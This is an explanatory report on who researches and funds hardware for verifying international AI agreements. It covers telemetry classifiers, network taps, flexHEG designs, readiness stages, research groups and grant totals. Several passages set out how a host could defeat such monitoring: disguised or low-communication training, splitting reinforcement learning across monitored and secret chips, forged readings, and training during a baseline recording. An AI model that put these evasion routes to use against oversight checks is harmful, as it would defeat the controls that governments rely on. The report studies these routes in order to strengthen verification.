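# Who is building and funding hardware to verify AI agreements

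## What verification hardware is and what a usable system must do

Verification hardware is any chip feature, device or sensor that produces evidence about how an owner is using AI chips. Researchers propose it mainly for international agreements. If two governments agreed to limit AI, say by banning the training of models above a certain size, each would want to know whether the other was complying, but neither would want to hand over its models, code or customers' data to prove its own compliance. The field is young. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a survey led from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, found only a handful of papers on the subject from 2023 to 2025, and nobody had yet built or stress-tested many of the proposed technologies.

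The party under examination is the host: the state or company that runs the data centre, and which may try to cheat. The party that checks the host's claims is the verifier. (Technical papers often write "prover" for the host.)

### Why an inspector cannot simply look

AI chips are mainly used for training and inference. In training, they run examples through a model, compute how each of its numerical parameters, or weights, should change, and update them. In inference, they run a finished model to answer requests. The same racks can do both, so an inspector walking the aisles would see the same machines and cables in either case. Testing the host's public AI products does not help much either. Baker and colleagues point out that such tests miss any model the host keeps for itself, and that a dishonest host might recognise a test and behave well during it.

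Training and inference leave different physical traces. Computing the changes to the weights takes about twice as much work as running the model forwards, so training uses roughly three times the energy of inference for the same amount of text. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier on this difference. Every second, it takes nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. It told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy over 1,404 runs on nine models of chip. It also caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips, the case closest to a large training run, though the machines tested had no more than eight chips. The detection rate fell to between 43% and 87% when attackers knew how the classifier worked and used a disguise it had not seen before.

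All these figures hold only if the readings are genuine. A host that controls the machine's software could send fake ones, and Rahman and Tajdari say their method depends on protected hardware. The verifier could demand full access instead, but it would then see the host's most valuable secrets. Arms-control specialists use the term information barrier for equipment that measures something secret and reveals only an agreed answer, such as yes or no. Much verification hardware is an attempt to build one for computation.

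### What a host might have to prove

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worked through three kinds of claim: where the chips are, whether they carried out a large training run, and whether test results belong to the model in question. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, added rules about what people may do with an approved model. In the host's mouth, such claims would sound like this:

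- These chips are still in the data centre where we declared them.
- These chips did only inference.
- This training run stayed under the agreed amount of computation.
- The model now serving customers is the one that passed the safety tests.
- Nobody here used an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign.

A host can lie about its compliance with any of these limits by misdescribing work it has declared or by leaving work out. For the training limit, the verifier therefore has to check the declared run and confirm that the remaining chip-hours were too few for a second one. A rational cheat would target the weakest check, so Baker and colleagues judge a whole regime by its weakest part. Devices in declared data centres cannot rule out the existence of an undeclared one. For that, the verifier depends on tracking chips from the factory onwards, inspections,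 whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies.

Experts disagree about how detailed the evidence must be. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, lists the split of computing power between training and inference among the things a verifier could check now or soon. Cankaya considers that split too coarse, because it gives little information about which models ran or what they were for, and wants evidence that identifies every pass of data through a model. The detail needed depends on the treaty, since the split between training and inference is enough for a ban on large new models but not for a ban on certain uses.

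### Four families of hardware

A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a function in or beside an AI chip that reports or restricts how the chip is used. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes locking chips into small groups, with fast links inside each group and very slow links outside it, so that the groups are hard to combine for a large training run. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) is a proposed open-source processor that sits with the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure and applies agreed rules to the chip.

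Chips already on sale can do part of the verification by attestation. Confidential computing runs code in a protected area of a chip that the machine's owner cannot read or alter through software. Remote attestation is a signed statement from the chip about which firmware and software it is running. Both depend on a root of trust, a small component that must work correctly for every later security check to be reliable.

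Network taps with recomputation require no changes to the AI chips. A tap on the data centre's cables records or fingerprints the traffic. In the design of *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the verifier receives only hashes, short codes that can later confirm what the data were without revealing them. The verifier then picks a random sample of the work, and trusted machines rerun it to check whether the results match. Hosts could previously have blamed a mismatch on rounding noise in the chips, but the experiments in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reproduced inference results to the last bit once the settings were known.

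Physical sensors measure power, temperature or electromagnetic emissions, and the verifier compares the readings with those the declared work should have produced. Like taps, they suit a retrofit, which means adding verification hardware to data centres and chips already in use. They are imprecise, so a small amount of hidden work can fall within the margin of error.

### An opponent that may include the chip's maker

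In ordinary computer security, the customer has someone to trust. A bank that doubts its cloud provider, for example, can still rely on the company that made the chip. Cankaya assumes, as the worst case, that the host is a government acting together with every company on its territory. The chips' owner and the cloud provider renting them out would then both work against the verifier, and so would the manufacturer if it were a domestic firm. A signed statement from a chip proves little when the company that installed the signing key is part of the deception. Taking the chip apart may not reveal tampering, because researchers have hidden malicious functions in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuit elements. Confidential computing was a commercial product first, and Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, warns against relying on it if a state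 such as the United States or China tried hard to break it.

The host also has reason to distrust the verifier, whose device inside the host's data centre would be well placed to steal model weights. The host will therefore want to see everything that leaves the device. Cankaya concludes that designers should stop looking for a chip both sides trust and instead have each side's own equipment check the other's.

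The verifier has an advantage because a host that stays in the agreement wants to keep any cheating secret. Cryptographers call such an opponent a covert adversary. Cheating is not worthwhile for the host if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. Random sampling can make detection likely with few rechecks. If the verifier rechecks one logged job in a thousand, a host that ran 5,000 forbidden jobs has a less than 1% chance (0.999^5,000) of escaping detection. This calculation holds only if the log is complete and rechecking a forbidden job always detects the violation. A host would therefore try to defeat the logging or the rechecks, and it could practise in private on copies of the equipment.

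### Five stages of readiness

Researchers disagree about how close verification hardware is to being ready, partly because they mean different things by "ready". Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thought that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, but that others would need major investment. Scher and Thiergart thought that the vast majority of approaches still needed years of research. Dividing readiness into five stages helps to distinguish these judgements.

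| Stage | What exists | What it has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Paper design | A specification with numbers | Cheating would fail or cost too much, on assumptions that favour the cheat |
| Component prototype | One working part on a bench | The part does its job in the laboratory |
| Pilot | A complete system on real machines with real workloads | The system runs at a bearable cost, with few false alarms and no leaks |
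| Pilot attacked by a red team | The same system, after testers independent of its builders have tried to defeat it | How much cheating gets through |
| System fit for a treaty | Equipment and procedures that rival governments accept | Each side will rest its security on the results |

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) uses a four-point scale, from speculative to currently deployable, adapted from engineering's technology readiness levels. Ansari rates software that classifies workloads as deployable today if the operator cooperates, but as near-term if the operator resists. Only the second rating matters for a treaty, so this report treats red-team attack as a separate stage.

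### One claim through all five stages

The claim "these chips did only inference" is a useful example because real proposals depend on it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an agreement that bans training above a set amount of computation but lets everyone keep using existing models.

A claim that chips run only inference has to be defined carefully before anyone designs hardware to verify it, because inference can be part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by making many attempts at a task and learning from the scores, and making the attempts is inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a 2026 forum post, describes how a host could use 95% of its chips, all of them monitored, to generate attempts and compute the updates on the other 5% at a secret site. The host would have to keep sending new versions of the model back to the monitored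 chips, so a usable claim has to cover which weights enter those machines and how often. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that once a model can do AI research by itself, inference alone may break an agreement that restricts such research.

*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* is a paper design from the company Lucid Computing. It divides a data centre into pods of 72 chips, each pod just large enough to serve a model of about six trillion parameters, and caps each pod's outside connection at one gigabit per second. A router assigns requests to pods at random, so that pods cannot easily pass work to one another. Lucid estimates that training a model ten times larger would then take at least 350 times as many chips, or 350 times as long. That estimate came from an AI research tool, and the multiple falls to 35 if the cap is ten gigabits per second. The estimate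 covers only models larger than today's, and Lucid concedes that the guarantee is weaker for smaller ones.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested the idea of limiting traffic between machines, using two machines with two chips each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between them, while answering text requests averaged around 10 kilobytes per second. Generating images came closer to the proposed limit of one megabyte per second, with peaks of 700 kilobytes. They then tried DiLoCo, a training method in which machines synchronise only once every few hundred steps, and total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. They report that the limit withstood this, but 100 gigabytes can cross a link of that speed in a little over a day, so for a model as small as theirs the cap would delay training more than prevent it.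 The experiment is good evidence that the traffic differs, but the figures came from monitoring software on the host's own machines, sampled every 15 seconds, so they are no evidence that a dishonest host would report its traffic truthfully.

In a pilot, the cap would have to work across a whole facility, on every link, while customers used the service. Ordinary operations become a problem at this stage. Loading a model exceeded Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit. Under Lucid's looser cap, six terabytes of weights would take about 13 hours to reach one pod, and any exemption for loading could also be used for the reinforcement-learning trick. Web searches and code execution would have to move to machines outside the pods. False alarms also matter more. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of innocent work, equivalent to about 300 chips in a compliant data centre of 10,000,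 although the verifier can reduce false alarms by accepting more missed violations. Cankaya wants the whole retrofit to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

A red team attacking the pilot would need the powers of a real host: control of all the software, physical access, and spare equipment to practise on. It would try low-communication training, hidden wireless links, forged readings, and exploiting the split between open and secret sites. In Rahman and Tajdari's work, some attackers who could study the classifier evaded it up to 94% of the time, until the defenders retrained it. The same team played both sides, so the result is no substitute for an independent attack. A treaty negotiator needs this test to measure how much training a determined host can complete before the system detects it.

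A system fit for a treaty would need both governments to accept where the equipment came from, who installs it and who guards it, possibly for millions of devices. They would also need a procedure for alarms, because a failed check could mean either fraud or a faulty memory cell. The agreement would collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation, but excusing every fault would let cheats pass off violations as hardware failures. The limits on computation would need regular revision too, since by the estimates Barnett cites, the computation required to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the two sides never come to trust the monitoring, Barnett's last resort is to switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm that they have no power. This requires no new hardware but gives up all the income from inference.

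## Who does the research: policy institutes and technical groups

Most non-commercial research on verification hardware comes from a few think tanks, charities and university groups, and much of it still consists of paper designs. In a 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, and called even that count optimistic. IFP gave no method for its estimate, but attendance at meetings suggests a similar number. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that about 40 people came to a Berkeley workshop on verifying AI treaties. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on catastrophic risks, initiated the workshop.

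### From export controls to treaties

The idea first reached American policymakers as a way to enforce export controls. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, proposed a security module for every high-end data-centre chip. The module would block the chip from running if its firmware was out of date or if it lacked a current operating licence where the rules required one. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence. CNAS expected the module to be used first against smuggled chips and later for other purposes, including international agreements. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024) also started from export controls.

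An exporting government can trust its own chip maker to hold the licence keys, but a rival government in a treaty cannot. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), which appeared seven months after the CNAS report, started from international security, though its flexHEG design still put a processor beside each AI chip. By July 2025, Baker and colleagues had proposed six layers of verification, of which only one used features inside the chip, two used taps and sensors outside it, and three relied on people. Cankaya's retrofit, proposed in 2026, leaves the AI chips unchanged.

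This shift also changed who could do the work. CNAS expected chip companies to do most of the development, and estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years. Building a network tap or a power sensor does not require a chip company's help. Cankaya reported that the Berkeley participants grew more interested in engineering because small demonstrations could use off-the-shelf parts and still resemble treaty equipment. AI servers themselves are still expensive for a think tank or a university group. IFP put a single state-of-the-art server at hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack at over $3 million.

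Export controls still motivate part of the field. *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for proposals, sought a prototype that would locate Nvidia chips by timing their replies to servers at known places. It cited American export rules that suggested such timings as evidence of compliance. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, hoped that verification built into chips would let the United States sell them more widely. A device good enough to deter smugglers may fail against a government, so it matters which opponent a proposal's designers had in mind.

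### What the institutes produce

Among the policy institutes, RAND appears closest to building prototypes. In May 2026 it was hiring researchers and engineers to develop them, as were two companies, Amodo and Lucid Computing, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the organisers' account of a workshop on verification. RAND's main publication on the subject is a survey by Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts for it. Baker and colleagues thought that hosts could probably get round every technical layer until researchers made substantial progress. They wrote that someone still has to design, or find among existing products, suitable network taps, analogue sensors and tamper-proof enclosures for servers, and to build small computing clusters that both sides can guard.

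RAND's researchers have since taken up narrower problems. At the May workshop, Anjay Friedman led a discussion on logging a model's inputs and outputs completely enough that the computation could be rerun later. Baker outlined a method that would require no new devices. The verifier would test what a machine's memory holds or ask for proof that the host has erased it. Such a test is useful because a memory full of agreed data has no room for a hidden model.

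The largest group with a public list of members is Oxford's Hardware AI Governance Lab, part of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It lists 16 people, many of them affiliates with posts elsewhere. Amro Awad and Robert Trager direct the lab jointly. It planned to publish its first hardware design in late 2026 and then support proof-of-concept systems. The initiative also led *Verification for International AI Governance*, which concludes that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could after five years of serious effort. The paper proposes combining special-purpose devices in data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have verified, where confidential checks can run.

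The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that favours an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, has a technical governance team that writes for treaty negotiators. It published Cankaya's design as a working paper to find out where researchers agree and disagree. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has contributed more to writing reports than to building equipment. Onni Aarne of IAPS helped write the first flexHEG report with two staff members of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government research funder. Two IAPS researchers worked on the Oxford report.

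The Washington think tanks argue for programmes that others would run. IFP has called for a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy, arguing that no organisation now has a mandate to make verification technology deployable. In 2026 it was also inviting proposals on verification and offering to help the winners find money and a team. IFP had earlier published Ammann and Dalrymple's essay, which proposed a three-year open research programme that would hand a mature prototype to industry. CNAS has no known hardware project, but one of its researchers, Janet Egan, contributed to the Oxford report. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants to begin with auditors. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposed that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing power between AI research, safety research and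 customers, and that outside auditors check the reports.

Funding is harder to trace than publications. Oxford's page for its lab lists no funder, and MIRI's page for Cankaya's paper lists neither a funder nor the team's size. Some support is visible from events. The logo of Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, appeared beside those of the two hosts on the May workshop's publicity. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, was running an incubator for people who wanted to found or join organisations in the field.

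### Who came to the AViD workshop

FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, two American non-profits that research AI safety, held the Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD) workshop on 17 May 2026. It ran alongside the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading academic conference on computer security, and over 100 researchers and engineers attended. That is twice IFP's estimate for the whole field, but the workshop also covered confidential audits of AI models and assurance for business customers, so many attendees probably did not work on treaties.

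The talks covered both commercial security products and equipment for rival states. Amean Asad of the company Confidential AI discussed why current confidential computing does not suit the largest models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory. Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois spoke on zero-knowledge proofs, which let a host prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data. Such proofs used to take many orders of magnitude longer than the inference, but the organisers think two years of progress have made real-time proofs for the largest models plausible in the coming years. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype for recomputation that tolerates small differences between runs. Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp, attending for the research training programme MATS, described early measurements of the power signatures of AI chips.

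Other speakers dealt with attacks on the equipment. Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute showed ways to detect tampering from the hardware's physical properties. Quintus Kilbourn of Flashbots, a cryptocurrency research company, talked about open-source hardware that outsiders could inspect, and Adam Chlipala of MIT discussed cheaper ways to prove mathematically that a design has no flaws of a given kind. None of the eleven participants the organisers name came from a chip manufacturer, a leading AI developer or a Chinese institution, the groups whose cooperation a treaty system would eventually need.

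Proving which version of a model is running drew particular attention. It looks feasible with current methods and has paying customers, and Anthropic has publicly committed to a prototype. The wider field has also moved toward verifying inference. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, accepts that checking inference is useful but warns against putting most of the field's effort into it. A treaty whose verifiers can check only inference has to ban training outright, while one with harder checks on training could let some of it continue.

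### How few names connect the papers

Six publications contain much of the published thinking on hardware for AI treaties: the flexHEG report by Petrie and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart's review of mechanisms, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, the RAND survey, the Oxford report and Cankaya's design. They have 44 authors in total. Five of them (James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Gabriel Kulp, Miles Brundage and Aaron Scher) worked on two of the publications each, and the rest on one. Those five connect every publication except Cankaya's in a single network of co-authors. Cankaya is an affiliate of the Oxford lab, where six of the other authors also hold positions.

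The total of 44 overstates the technical workforce. The Oxford report alone accounts for 27 of the entries, and its authors include specialists in nuclear non-proliferation and arms control who do not design chips. The overlap also makes it harder for a funder to find independent reviewers, because a well-qualified reviewer will often have written with the applicant or the applicant's colleagues. For the same reason, agreement between institutes is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears. Mauricio Baker of RAND, for example, commented on IFP's report.

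Most of these people work in the United States or Britain. The affiliations in the Oxford report also include the Technion in Israel, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and a Spanish-language institute for the study of global catastrophic risks, but no institution in China. The closest link to China is an author from the Safe AI Forum, which has published a paper on the United States and China. Cankaya reported that participants at the Berkeley workshop found a treaty-oriented verification community in mainland China to be "essentially nonexistent". They could have missed government work or research that never appeared in English. If they were right, the equipment now in development will come to Chinese officials from abroad.

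### Checking a map like this one

Any list of who does this research goes out of date quickly. For *AI Safety Ecosystem Research*, deathisbad (2026) spent several weeks estimating the staff and spending of every AI safety organisation, almost entirely from public information, and described the result as a snapshot from just before a flood of new money. Someone about to fund verification hardware can do the same on a smaller scale using four kinds of record, each with different gaps.

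| Record | What it adds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | Individuals outside the known institutes | Engineers who build without publishing, and secret work |
| Grant lists and calls | What funders want, and whom they chose | Work that institutes or companies pay for themselves |
| Job adverts | Teams that are about to start building | Teams with no vacancies, and whether anyone took the job |
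| Workshop programmes | Newcomers from neighbouring fields | People without an invitation or a visa |

The search for publications should go by subject, because a search by institute could miss single-author papers such as Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026). Kimpson used a sensor coil to record an AI chip's supply current during 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. A monitor that had learned only from permitted work caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That rate is low for one chip, but in a data centre with 10,000 separately monitored chips it would produce over 1,000 false alarms an hour. The method also depends on an initial recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording,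 the monitor can miss later training without any sign that it has failed.

Publications are also a poor guide to who is active now. Of the eleven people whom the AViD organisers name, only Baker and Kulp are among the 44 people who wrote the six main papers. A workshop programme can overstate who is active, since one talk does not show that the speaker works on verification full-time. Grant calls and job adverts record only intentions, so they do not show whether anyone built the chip-location prototype that one call requested, or what RAND's engineers had running by December after its recruitment in May.

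Counting individual people is better than adding up each institute's team, which would count some researchers twice. Kulp appears under RAND in 2025 and MATS in 2026, and Cankaya is on both the MIRI and Oxford lists. Second-hand surveys can fill gaps but need checking against the originals. David (in Somerville) (2026) wrote one, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, on 1 December because no expert seemed to have done so, relied heavily on AI agents for the research, and warned readers to expect omissions. Teams inside chip companies and intelligence agencies may not appear in any of these records, and a funder can learn about them only by asking.

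## Who pays: counting the philanthropic grants

Charitable donors have held two funding rounds specifically for verification hardware. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), three donors backed nine grants totaling $4.1 million. Longview Philanthropy expected to award between $2 million and $10 million through its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, which closed in June 2025. The two rounds total $6.1 million to $14.1 million, but that range combines grants to named recipients with a budget Longview set before choosing any.

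A more careful total has to separate announced, recommended and paid sums. An announced sum is what a funder expects to spend. A recommended sum has a named recipient but may never be paid, and only a paid sum has reached the people doing the work. Most of the public figures are for announced or recommended sums. The same money can also appear more than once as it passes from a donor through an intermediary to a laboratory.

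### The 2024 flexHEG round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants for a few wealthy donors. Its flexHEG round drew money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; the Future of Life Institute (FLI); and Blake Borgeson, a co-founder of the drug-discovery company Recursion.

| Recipient | Tallinn | FLI | Borgeson | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | $1,094,000 | $0 | $135,000 | $1,229,000 |
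| Earendil, Security Layers Project | $682,000 | $0 | $96,000 | $778,000 |
| Earendil, Standards Infrastructure Project | $547,000 | $0 | $17,000 | $564,000 |
| University of Southern California | $0 | $493,000 | $19,000 | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | $376,000 | $0 | $85,000 | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | $0 | $254,000 | $17,000 | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $0 | $209,000 | $24,000 | $233,000 |
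| Mila | $0 | $23,000 | $6,000 | $29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $0 | $21,000 | $1,000 | $22,000 |
| **Total** | **$2,699,000** | **$1,000,000** | **$400,000** | **$4,099,000** |

Three companies, Amodo, Earendil and TamperSec, received about $3.03 million, or 74% of the grant money. Universities received about $1.05 million, or 25%, if Quebec's AI institute Mila counts as one. Earendil received the most, $1.34 million across its two projects.

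Tallinn funded only companies, FLI funded only universities and non-profits, and Borgeson funded every project. The split is probably for legal reasons, since charities such as FLI usually find it simpler to give to other non-profits than to businesses.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had planned to distribute $1 million to $4 million and asked for prototypes within 12 months. The final payments could be higher or lower than the table shows. The fund warned that some grants might not happen if donors found them too difficult or slow to arrange, and said it might offer extra money to teams that finished early. Companies and individuals could apply only from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, which excluded Chinese companies. Charities in other countries could apply, possibly on stricter terms. Longview's call was open to all countries.

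These are modest sums for hardware. IFP puts the price of a full rack of current AI servers at over $3 million, so the whole round would have bought one rack and left about $1 million for everything else. Amodo's grant, the largest, would have bought less than half a rack.

### How the fund chose

The fund calls its method the S-Process, short for Simulation Process. Advisers called recommenders read the applications, and each estimates how much good each applicant would do with extra money, depending on how much it already has. The donors similarly estimate how much they want to rely on each recommender. Software uses both sets of numbers to simulate many ways of delegating the decision. The recommenders adjust their figures as they discuss the applications, and the donors can make final changes.

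Under this method, one enthusiastic recommender can be enough to get a project funded. In a simplified example, two recommenders each allocate $500,000. One thinks a tamper-detecting enclosure is the best project on the list, and the other thinks it is worthless. The project can still get up to $500,000 from the first recommender, whereas a committee that averaged their scores might have rejected it. The fund says it generally prefers projects that excite at least one recommender over projects that every recommender likes.

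The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommendation of $572,000 for IAPS. One of the fund's three panels that year accounted for $538,000 of this, and another recommended nothing.

The method suits a young field, where experts disagree about which designs will work and a failed prototype costs little. It also makes a grant weak evidence of wide expert support. The flexHEG round had only four recommenders, two of them anonymous. The rules allowed them to publicly disown any of the nine grants, and none did, but that doesn't show that all four agreed with every grant.

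### What became of Longview's call

Longview asked for five kinds of work:

- designs and prototypes, such as systems that locate a chip or limit how fast data can leave it
- tamper-resistant enclosures that fit chips already on sale
- attempts to break new and existing security features
- a research organisation dedicated to building flexHEGs
- workshops and conferences

Longview was considering an initial grant of $2 million to $10 million for the research organisation, the same range as for the whole call, so the organisation could have received most of the money. It was one of the five kinds of work in the call, so the call's budget already includes its grant. *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, the request for a chip-location prototype mentioned earlier, appears to be another notice of the same call, so it adds no money to the total either.

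Longview aimed to decide within three months of receiving a full proposal, so it had probably made most of its decisions by early 2026. The call does not list the winners. In a later summary of its work, Longview said it had directed over $50 million to more than 50 projects in 2025 and had helped start the field of hardware-enabled mechanisms. It sends reports on its private funds only to donors, partly so that those funds can support confidential projects. Its public fund raised $1.5 million in 2025 and made six grants, and the summary mentions no hardware among them. Any awards from the call therefore probably came from private money. Someone planning a programme would have to ask Longview what it funded, and until then the $2 million to $10 million should be counted separately.

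### Smaller grants and double counting

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Initiative Committee makes grants without an open call. In 2024 it gave Tallinn's money to three more flexHEG prototyping efforts: $500,000 to the company Saturn Data, $200,000 to the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure and $100,000 to Jacob Lagerros. The fund's list has two identical entries for Lagerros. They could be two payments, but a clerical duplicate is at least as likely, so the total is at least $800,000 and could be $900,000. The fund describes these as grants it has made, which is firmer than a recommendation.

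The committee's list also includes $700,000 from Tallinn to Longview for general support. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave Longview almost $16 million for general support in October 2024. Neither gift belongs in the total, because any of that money Longview spent on verification hardware would be counted again as one of Longview's own grants. The safest rule is to count money only when it reaches the team doing the work.

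Individual researchers can also get money through Manifund, a charity that runs a website for small grants. Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026) describes a project at the Sorbonne in Paris on zero-knowledge proofs of how much computation a training run used. The applicant asked for about $8,000 a month for 4 to 12 months, or $32,000 to $96,000. Manifund approved the grant in the summer of 2026 on the recommendation of grantmaking.ai. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* describes that programme as a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000, paid out by Manifund. If the whole award came from the round, it was probably between $32,000 and $50,000. The grant appears on both websites, so a total that draws on both could count it twice. The applicant also reported about $60,000 from Coefficient Giving for other work.

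Some offers help people start projects but don't pay for hardware. IFP pays $10,000 to the author of each project plan it publishes, and each plan is less than 2,000 words long. Its suggested topics include proving that a data centre runs only approved models, and checking AI chips for hidden back doors. Any grant that follows a plan would appear in the donor's accounts. The plan by Ammann and Dalrymple came with an appeal for people to build the project.

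Coefficient Giving's *Navigators Incubator* pays people roughly their current salary, up to a cap, for six months to two years while they develop a plan and recruit a team. The first group will work on AI security, and one of the six problems listed is verifying large computing workloads. Successful participants could then pitch for $10 million or more, but Coefficient does not guarantee a grant. A $10 million grant would be about twice the total of all flexHEG awards with named recipients.

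Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* offered a total of $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year for areas including protected computing environments and hardware attestation. None of its four examples of past projects concerned verification hardware, so the count should exclude this annual budget. It should also exclude the quick grants linked to the AViD workshop until their amounts are known.

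| Source of money | Amount | Public status | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| flexHEG round, 2024 | $4.1M | Recommended | Count |
| Initiative Committee, 2024 | $0.8M to $0.9M | Made | Count |
| Longview's call, 2025 | $2M to $10M | Announced | Show as a separate range |
| Manifund project, 2026 | $32,000 to $96,000 requested | Approved | Count once, when the sum is known |
| IFP's call | $10,000 per published plan | On offer | Leave out |
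| Navigators Incubator | Salaries, then possibly $10M or more | On offer | Leave out until there is an award |

The flexHEG round and the committee's grants together come to $4.9 million, or $5.0 million with the second Lagerros entry. Adding Longview's range would raise the total to between $6.9 million and $15 million.

### General support and later rounds

The fund's 2025 round was much larger, at $34.33 million, all of it from Tallinn. None of its listed purposes mentions verification hardware. Amodo, Earendil and TamperSec are not on the list of recipients, although the 12 months that the flexHEG call allowed for prototypes would have ended around the end of 2025. Amodo was still hiring for verification work in May 2026, so it presumably had other income.

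The 2025 list does include general support for five organisations that work on verification among other subjects:

- MIRI, $1.61 million
- RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, $1.02 million
- FAR.AI, $0.92 million
- IAPS, $0.57 million
- the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, $0.31 million

Together these grants total $4.43 million. Counting all of it would nearly double the $4.9 million for named flexHEG projects, but the five organisations can spend the money on any of their work. If they spent a tenth of it on verification hardware, the total would rise by about $440,000. Only the organisations can provide the actual share.

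About $2.43 million of the $4.43 million was also conditional, because it was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors contribute. Across the whole round, the fund had distributed $6.15 million when it announced the results. Another $18.42 million was awaiting payment, and most of the rest depended on matching donations.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund set aside $10 million to $20 million for the main track of its 2026 round and expected to announce its grant recommendations in September. Those grants should be counted in the same way, with general support kept separate from money for a named hardware project.

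### Small sums from few donors

The Alignment Project, a British programme in a neighbouring field, funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. It has £27 million, or about $35 million at $1.30 to the pound, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The two verification rounds total between a sixth and two-fifths of that. The comparison is rough because the British total includes government and company money and covers many subjects, from mathematics to economics. Still, hardware teams have to buy and sometimes destroy equipment, while alignment researchers can do much of their work with pens, laptops and rented computers.

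AI verification may be short of people as well as money. The Alignment Project received over 800 applications from 466 institutions for its first 60 grants. IFP estimates that 50 people work in all of technical AI verification, so a hardware fund the size of the Alignment Project would probably struggle to find enough qualified applicants. Longview offered to pair promising applicants with collaborators, and Coefficient is willing to pay salaries before a project exists, so both funders seem to think the field also lacks founders.

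The Alignment Project also draws on more donors. Its partners include government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, several charities and some of the largest AI companies. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. In the flexHEG round, Tallinn supplied 66% of the money, or 71% with the Initiative Committee's grants included. He accounted for 89% of the money due to the companies in that round. FLI is a separate donor, but Tallinn helped to found it, so the two may not make fully independent judgements.

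Depending on one donor has some advantages. The flexHEG call closed in October 2024, and the fund expected to make awards by the end of December, which is fast for research funding. A donor who believes in an idea can also pay for it before governments or customers want it.

The disadvantage is that priorities can change just as quickly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* puts its main 2024 round at $19.86 million, so the flexHEG round made up about 17% of the two combined. A year later the fund had more money to give but named no hardware project. This may be weak evidence about Tallinn's interest, since the 2025 round was a general one and hardware teams may not have applied. Either way, a company that needed the money to pay engineers would not have had it. A programme that needs several years to get from a bench prototype to a pilot that has been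 tested against attacks would be safer with at least two funders who decide separately, and with funding for the later stages agreed in advance.

### New money since July 2026

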